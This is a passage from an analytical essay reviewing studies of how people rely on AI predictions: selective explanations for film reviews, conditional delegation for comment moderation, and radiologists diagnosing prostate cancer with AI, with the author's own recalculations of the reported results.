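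The study also did not test what happens when the AI is wrong. The classifier's score on butterflies and moths works out to one error in 40 test pictures, too few to study over-reliance. Persuasive support gave the best results because it steered people towards a prediction that was nearly always right, but it would steer them just as firmly towards a wrong one. Liu and colleagues warn of this and advise against using persuasive support in practice.

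Neutral support is safer, but it can still mislead people. If the AI's representation places a moth among the butterflies, the nearest butterfly may well look like the better match, and a person who picks it will repeat the AI's mistake without having seen its prediction.

### Highlighting only what people find relevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), another paper Tan co-wrote, did test people on wrong predictions. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI showed its label and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. In the selective version, a second, simpler model greyed out words that people would consider irrelevant, such as "this" or "to". It had learned which words to grey out from people's comments on ten sample reviews.

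The AI was right on 85% of reviews overall, but Lai and colleagues chose test reviews so that it was wrong on half. In their first study, all 118 participants saw the same 20 reviews, and those in the selective groups first said which words they thought mattered. Selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance. Mistakes were concentrated in two of the reviews, which made the test a poor one.

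The quality of people's input also mattered. Participants who criticised the AI's highlights endorsed about 52 different words each, while those who had to name important words themselves named about 11. The words they named were mainly words of praise, and the model trained on their answers often greyed out useful words such as "best".

The second study had 161 participants and used the earlier group's criticisms as input. Lai and colleagues randomly selected new reviews for half of the participants.

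| Randomly drawn reviews | Ordinary highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct predictions overruled | 6.4% | 4.9% |

The last row, calculated from the published figures, shows that people caught more of the AI's errors while overruling slightly fewer of its correct predictions, so they did not simply become more suspicious of it. On the fixed set of 20 reviews, however, selective explanations again made no significant difference, and the trend was slightly negative.

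The team's 82% accuracy is not evidence of complementary performance, because the AI it beat was wrong half the time. If the AI had had its usual accuracy of 85%, and people had followed and overruled it at the same rates, the team would have scored about 91% with selective highlights and 88% with ordinary ones. But people may well behave differently when the AI errs less often, and the study did not measure how well they judged the reviews without the AI.

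The improvement seems to come from people knowing what praise and complaint look like. When the AI was wrong, greying out irrelevant words raised the share of remaining highlights that supported the right answer from 36% to 44%. In this case, fitting the explanation to people's intuitions exposed errors instead of hiding them.

That may not carry over to discovering tasks, where people's intuitions are often less sound. With fake hotel reviews, the same method might well grey out "Chicago", which looks irrelevant but is one of the best clues. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is uncertain when the people providing input know little about the task, and suggest asking experts. They also acknowledge that selecting reasons can conflict with showing faithfully how the model works, so they greyed words out instead of deleting them.

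### Deciding in advance where the AI may act

All these designs require a person to look at every case, which is impossible for a moderator facing thousands of comments. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton, Tan and colleagues (2022) had people decide beforehand which kinds of comment to entrust to the AI. A moderator searches for a keyword, looks at how the AI labels comments containing it, and adds the keyword to a list if the labels seem reliable. The system then reports a comment only if it contains a listed keyword and the AI labels it toxic. This is meant to prevent over-reliance by keeping the AI away from comments it handles badly.

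The researchers had seen the need for this when they tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum. The moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised too many false alarms.

In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers acted as moderators, half on Wikipedia comments like those in the AI's training data and half on Reddit comments, which were out-of-distribution. Some saw only the AI's labels, some also saw highlighted words, and some saw the labels, the highlights and a list of the 15 words the AI relied on most often. A comparison group wrote traditional rules, which report every comment containing a keyword. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic.

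On both sites, delegation had higher precision than the AI alone. On Wikipedia it also beat the traditional rules, a result Lai and colleagues call complementary performance. The AI could detect, for example, whether "you" was part of an insult, which a plain keyword rule cannot do. On Reddit, delegation did no better than the traditional rules because the AI was too weak. Even among the comments it flagged with high confidence, about two in five were false alarms.

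The Wikipedia result shows complementary performance only in a narrow sense. It measures precision, which a system can raise by acting on fewer comments and which ignores the toxic comments the system misses. Lai and colleagues defend using precision by arguing that volunteer moderators have limited time and already ignore comments outside their rules. But the result can't be compared directly with experiments in which people had to answer every case.

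It also complicates the hope behind Liu, Lai and Tan's 2021 experiments that people would add the most on out-of-distribution cases, where the AI is weak, because people who delegate decisions need cases where the AI is strong.

On Reddit, people who saw the list of words that most influenced the AI produced sets of rules with lower precision than those who wrote traditional rules or saw only the AI's labels. Lai and colleagues think that participants copied familiar swear words from the list without checking how the AI performed on them. Such words were a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia, but Reddit users often swear without attacking anyone. The list matched people's idea of toxic language, and it misled them where the AI was least reliable. Experienced moderators, who know how people talk on their own forums, might have been harder to mislead, but the experiment did not include any.

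## Radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer with AI

Most of Tan's experiments relied on crowdworkers, and trained professionals might be better at knowing when to overrule an AI. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with Tan as last author, tested this with eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy. They looked at prostate MRI scans and decided whether each patient had clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer above the lowest grade. This is a discovering task because a biopsy determines the correct answer. It is also hard, and even experienced radiologists often disagree.

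### Two studies with the same eight people

Chen and colleagues trained a standard image-analysis network on 1,211 scans. It gave a yes-or-no answer and outlined any suspicious areas. In the first study, each radiologist judged 75 scans alone, seeing the AI's prediction after each judgment and then having the chance to change the diagnosis. At least 30 days later, the radiologists received a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and the accuracy of the two together. They then judged 100 scans, 50 of them repeats, with the AI's prediction shown from the start.

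| Accuracy | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second study, 100 scans | – | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| The 50 shared scans, first study | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| The 50 shared scans, second study | – | 64.7% | 70.0% |

As with crowdworkers, the AI alone was the most accurate, followed by radiologists with AI and then radiologists alone. But accuracy is a crude measure here. In the first study, 52 of the 75 patients had no significant cancer, so answering "no cancer" every time would have matched the AI's 69.3%. The AI found 82.6% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 63.5% of the other patients (its specificity). Radiologists with AI scored 80.4% and 59.9%, and radiologists alone 78.3% and 56.5%, so the order is the same on both measures.

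The benefit of AI assistance in the first study was small. Radiologists changed 40 of their 600 diagnoses after seeing the prediction, 29 for the better and 11 for the worse. Five of the eight radiologists became more accurate, two stayed the same and one got worse. Chen and colleagues report the gain as statistically significant. Chacha Chen, the lead author and Tan's doctoral student, later retested it in a thesis, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (2025), and found that it was not significant. But the retest treated a radiologist's two diagnoses of the same scan as unrelated samples, which makes a real change harder to detect.

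None of the eight radiologists was more accurate than the AI in either study. One tied with it in the first study, after overruling it only twice and being right once. Chen and colleagues nonetheless write that individuals "occasionally" achieved complementary performance. They mean that on the shared scans, a few assisted radiologists had a better balance of sensitivity and specificity than the AI could have had at any setting. Only 16 of those 50 patients had cancer, so their advantage could be due to chance.

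### Did the radiologists rely on the AI too little?

Chen and colleagues attribute the team's shortfall to under-reliance. They break down the first study's 600 decisions in an appendix but do not sort them into the four outcomes. The totals here, and the figures derived from them, are calculated from that appendix.

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's final diagnosis agrees | 333 | 120 |
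| Radiologist's final diagnosis overrules | 83 | 64 |

The radiologists overruled 64 wrong AI predictions and 83 correct ones, so they made 19 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. They also agreed with 120 wrong predictions. Tan's earlier papers define this as over-reliance, and it was a more common error than overruling a correct prediction.

This is because in 112 of those 120 cases, the radiologist had already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's prediction. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only eight times. Over-reliance is the bigger problem, by 120 cases to 83, only if shared errors count towards it. Otherwise, under-reliance is far bigger, by 83 to 8. The paper's diagnosis is more sensible, since it seems odd to blame trust in the AI for a mistake that someone made without it. It also fits the definition of Guo and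 colleagues, which considers only cases where the person and the AI first disagree. Of these 181 cases, the AI was right in 109 (60%), but the radiologists switched to its answer in only 37 (20%).

Trusting the AI more would not have helped much on its own, though. If the radiologists had accepted the AI's answer in every disagreement, they would have gained 19 correct decisions and matched its accuracy. If they had always sided with whichever of the two was right, they would have made 488 correct decisions, or 81.3%, which is 91 more than they did. Gaining the other 72 would have required knowing when to accept the AI's answer and when to keep their own. The radiologists had some ability to do this, since 78% of their switches to the AI's answer were correct, compared with the 60% expected if they had chosen disagreements at random. But even if every choice had been correct, 37 switches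 would only have brought them level with the AI. To beat it, they had to switch more often and know when to do so. The 81.3% is an upper limit that assumes hindsight, and nobody knows how close a person could get to it using the information in a scan.

In the first study, radiologists were right 48 times out of 68 (71%) when they overruled the AI's prediction of cancer, but only 16 times out of 79 (20%) when they overruled its prediction of no cancer. In the second study, the figures were 64% and 15%. The radiologists would have been more accurate if they had still overruled the AI's predictions of cancer when they disagreed, but accepted all its predictions of no cancer.

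But accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, and few doctors consider them equally bad. In 16 of those 79 overrulings, the radiologist caught a cancer the AI had missed, and in the other 63 the radiologist raised a false alarm. Someone who considers a missed cancer more than about four times as bad as a false alarm would think the overrulings worthwhile. Chen and colleagues observe that radiologists tend to send suspicious cases for biopsy. Some of what they call under-reliance may therefore be a deliberate choice about which mistake to risk.

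### Rules for settling disagreements

Chen's thesis looks for reliance strategies that would achieve complementary performance. It applies the framework of Guo and colleagues to the 50 shared scans. Here their rational decision-maker sees only the radiologist's unaided answer and the AI's, and knows how often each combination goes with cancer. The best strategy depends on how bad a missed cancer is:

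- If it is about as bad as a false alarm, diagnose cancer only when both the radiologist and the AI do.
- If it is twice as bad, always follow the AI.
- If only missed cancers matter, diagnose cancer when either does. (The thesis links this strategy to specificity, apparently by mistake, since it maximises sensitivity.)

Chen emphasises the first strategy as a simple way to improve on both the radiologist and the AI. But the decision-maker in the thesis is guaranteed to do at least as well as both, because Chen scores the strategies on the same scans they were derived from.

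The counts from all 75 scans in the first study show the drawbacks of the two strategies. Eight radiologists read each scan, giving 184 readings of patients with cancer and 416 of patients without. The figures for the strategies are again calculated from the appendix.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 40 | 181 | 63.2% |
| Radiologist with AI | 36 | 167 | 66.2% |
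| AI alone | 32 | 152 | 69.3% |
| Cancer only if both agree | 59 | 99 | 73.7% |
| Cancer if either does | 13 | 234 | 58.8% |

Requiring agreement beats the AI by more than four points but misses nearly twice as many cancers. The average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't reward a bias towards "no cancer", is 72.1% for this strategy and 73.0% for the AI.

The second strategy, always following the AI, is more damaging to the hope of complementary performance. Given the probabilities in the thesis, it is the best strategy when a missed cancer is between about 1.6 and 7 times as bad as a false alarm. On all 75 scans, the range is about 2 to 4 times. Within that range, adding a radiologist's yes-or-no answer to the AI's doesn't improve the decision. To do better, a team would need more information than the two answers, such as how confident the radiologist and the AI each are.

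*AI-assisted prostate cancer detection and localisation on biparametric MR by classifying radiologist-positives* (2024) suggests that combining radiologists and AI in another way can work. Researchers trained an AI only to recheck patients in whom a radiologist had already found something suspicious. On a dataset of more than 800 patients, with sensitivity fixed at 80%, this raised specificity from 36.3% to 44.1%. It reduced false alarms without missing more cancers, and no radiologist had to decide whether to trust the AI.

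### Feedback and the order of presentation

Before the second study, Chen and colleagues gave each radiologist a summary of their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity before and after seeing the AI's predictions, alongside the AI's scores on the same measures. The summary also showed how often the radiologist had changed a diagnosis and whether the changes had been right. Chen and colleagues asked the radiologists a question about the figures to check that they had read them.

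The team's accuracy then rose from 66.2% to 69.6%, but only because the new scans were easier. On the 50 scans used in both studies, it was 65.7% in the first and 64.7% in the second, and none of the differences between the studies on these scans was statistically significant. The second study also both added feedback and showed the AI's prediction first, so its results don't reveal whether one change helped while the other did harm.

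There are reasons to expect little from this kind of feedback. It consisted of totals, from which a radiologist can learn how often to trust the AI but not when. It also gave them no overwhelming reason to defer, since with AI assistance they had got between zero and six fewer of the 75 scans right than the AI had. On a five-point scale, their average rating of the AI's accuracy fell from 2.4 after the first study to 2.1 after the second, and their trust in it fell from 3 to 2.5. Several complained that it did badly in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate.

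Chen and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement nevertheless made radiologists follow the AI more. Final diagnoses matched its predictions 78.4% of the time, up from 75.5%, but the two figures come from different sets of scans. The thesis gives stronger evidence from scans common to both studies. In the first study, seven of the eight radiologists sided with the AI in at most about a fifth of disagreements. In the second, all eight sided with it in 36% to 57% of disagreements, and three did so more often than the rational decision-maker would have.

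This increase may be partly an artifact of how it was measured. Radiologists made no unaided diagnosis in the second study, so their disagreements with the AI have to be identified from their diagnoses in the first. Anyone who judged one of those scans differently a month later, for whatever reason, would count as having sided with the AI. If radiologists had really gone from siding with the AI in a fifth of disagreements to half, and otherwise kept to their earlier diagnoses, their overall agreement with it should have reached about 85%.

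A more recent study suggests that people who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment rarely change it. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, had six readers, from residents to experts, assess 100 patients alone and then immediately again with a commercial AI system. The readers changed 35 of 600 scores, close to the 40 of 600 in Chen and colleagues' first study. More than half of the changes came from the two residents. When readers lowered a suspicious score, a third of the patients had significant cancer, and when they raised a negative one, only one in eight did. Overall, the AI made no significant difference.

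Showing the AI's prediction first at least saved time. On the shared scans, radiologists took a median of 123 seconds alone, 145 seconds when the prediction came afterwards, and 116 seconds when it came first.

### Majority votes

The most hopeful result in Chen and colleagues' paper comes from pooling the eight radiologists' diagnoses of each scan by majority vote, with ties settled by the radiologists' stated confidence. In the first study, the vote of assisted radiologists was right on 73.3% of scans, compared with 69.3% for the AI and 68.0% for the vote of unassisted radiologists. Chen and colleagues call this complementary performance and report that the lead over the AI is statistically significant.

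In the first study, the vote got 55 scans right and the AI got 52. That lead disappeared in the second study, where the vote got 75 out of 100 right and the AI got 76. On the shared scans, the vote led 36 to 35 in the first study and tied with the AI at 35 in the second.

The significance test also overstates the evidence. Chen and colleagues used bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the data to estimate how much a result could vary by chance. Each sample contained 400 observations, but the vote and the AI each gave only one answer for each of the 75 scans. Sampling 400 makes the result look as precise as if there had been 400 scans. For example, they put the AI's accuracy between 64.7% and 73.8%, when 75 scans justify a range of roughly 59% to 80%.

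Their p-value of 0.046 for the vote's lead implies that the vote was right on ten scans that the AI got wrong, and wrong on seven that the AI got right. If the two were equally good, the vote would be right on at least ten of those 17 scans about 31% of the time.

Pooling may still be useful, since it was seven points more accurate than the average assisted radiologist in the first study and five points more accurate in the second. But it takes eight radiologists per scan, and the evidence that it is more accurate than the AI is weak.

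### Evidence from larger studies and hospital records

A much larger experiment on the same disease supports the main pattern. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), Twilt, Saha and colleagues recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans of 360 men. The readers judged each of their scans both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI combined five of the best systems from an international competition and gave each patient a score from 1 to 10 instead of a yes or no.

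Twilt and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a patient with cancer receives a higher suspicion score than one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.882 alone and 0.916 with AI, while the AI alone scored 0.947. Non-experts gained about three times as much from the AI as experts did. Readers with AI still did worse than the AI alone, so the shortfall that Chen and colleagues found is not limited to eight people or a mediocre AI. Twilt and colleagues suggest letting the AI alone diagnose the patients it is most confident about and having radiologists judge the rest. This resembles the conditional delegation that Tan and his co-authors tried with online comments.

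Medical experts have achieved complementary performance before. Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier example, a 2018 study of pathologists looking for breast cancer that had spread. They overlooked *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), in which pathologists grading tissue samples with AI had a higher median score than either the pathologists or the AI alone.

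These experiments all show how doctors behave during a few sessions with an unfamiliar system. To study behaviour over years, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) analysed 117,063 lung scans in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. The scans were read by 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI between 2019 and 2022 to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They rejected only 2–3% of its negative findings throughout.

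So the reluctance that Chen and colleagues observed may partly reflect inexperience with the AI. It is unclear whether the change was an improvement. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that radiologists may have learned that the AI's findings were usually right, or may have slipped into automation bias, deferring to the AI without enough scrutiny. The developers also improved the interface during these years, which could have affected agreement. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, while each radiologist came to read nearly twice as many of these scans per month.

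Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average. After years of use, some still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who opened a moderate share of the AI's alerts for a closer look. It was 81% both among those who rarely opened alerts and among those who opened the largest share. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely opened alerts ignored the AI, while those who opened the largest share checked it carefully.

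The hospital records show how often radiologists agreed with the AI, but not how often either was right. Follow-up scans help only a little. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's prediction and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the new scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.
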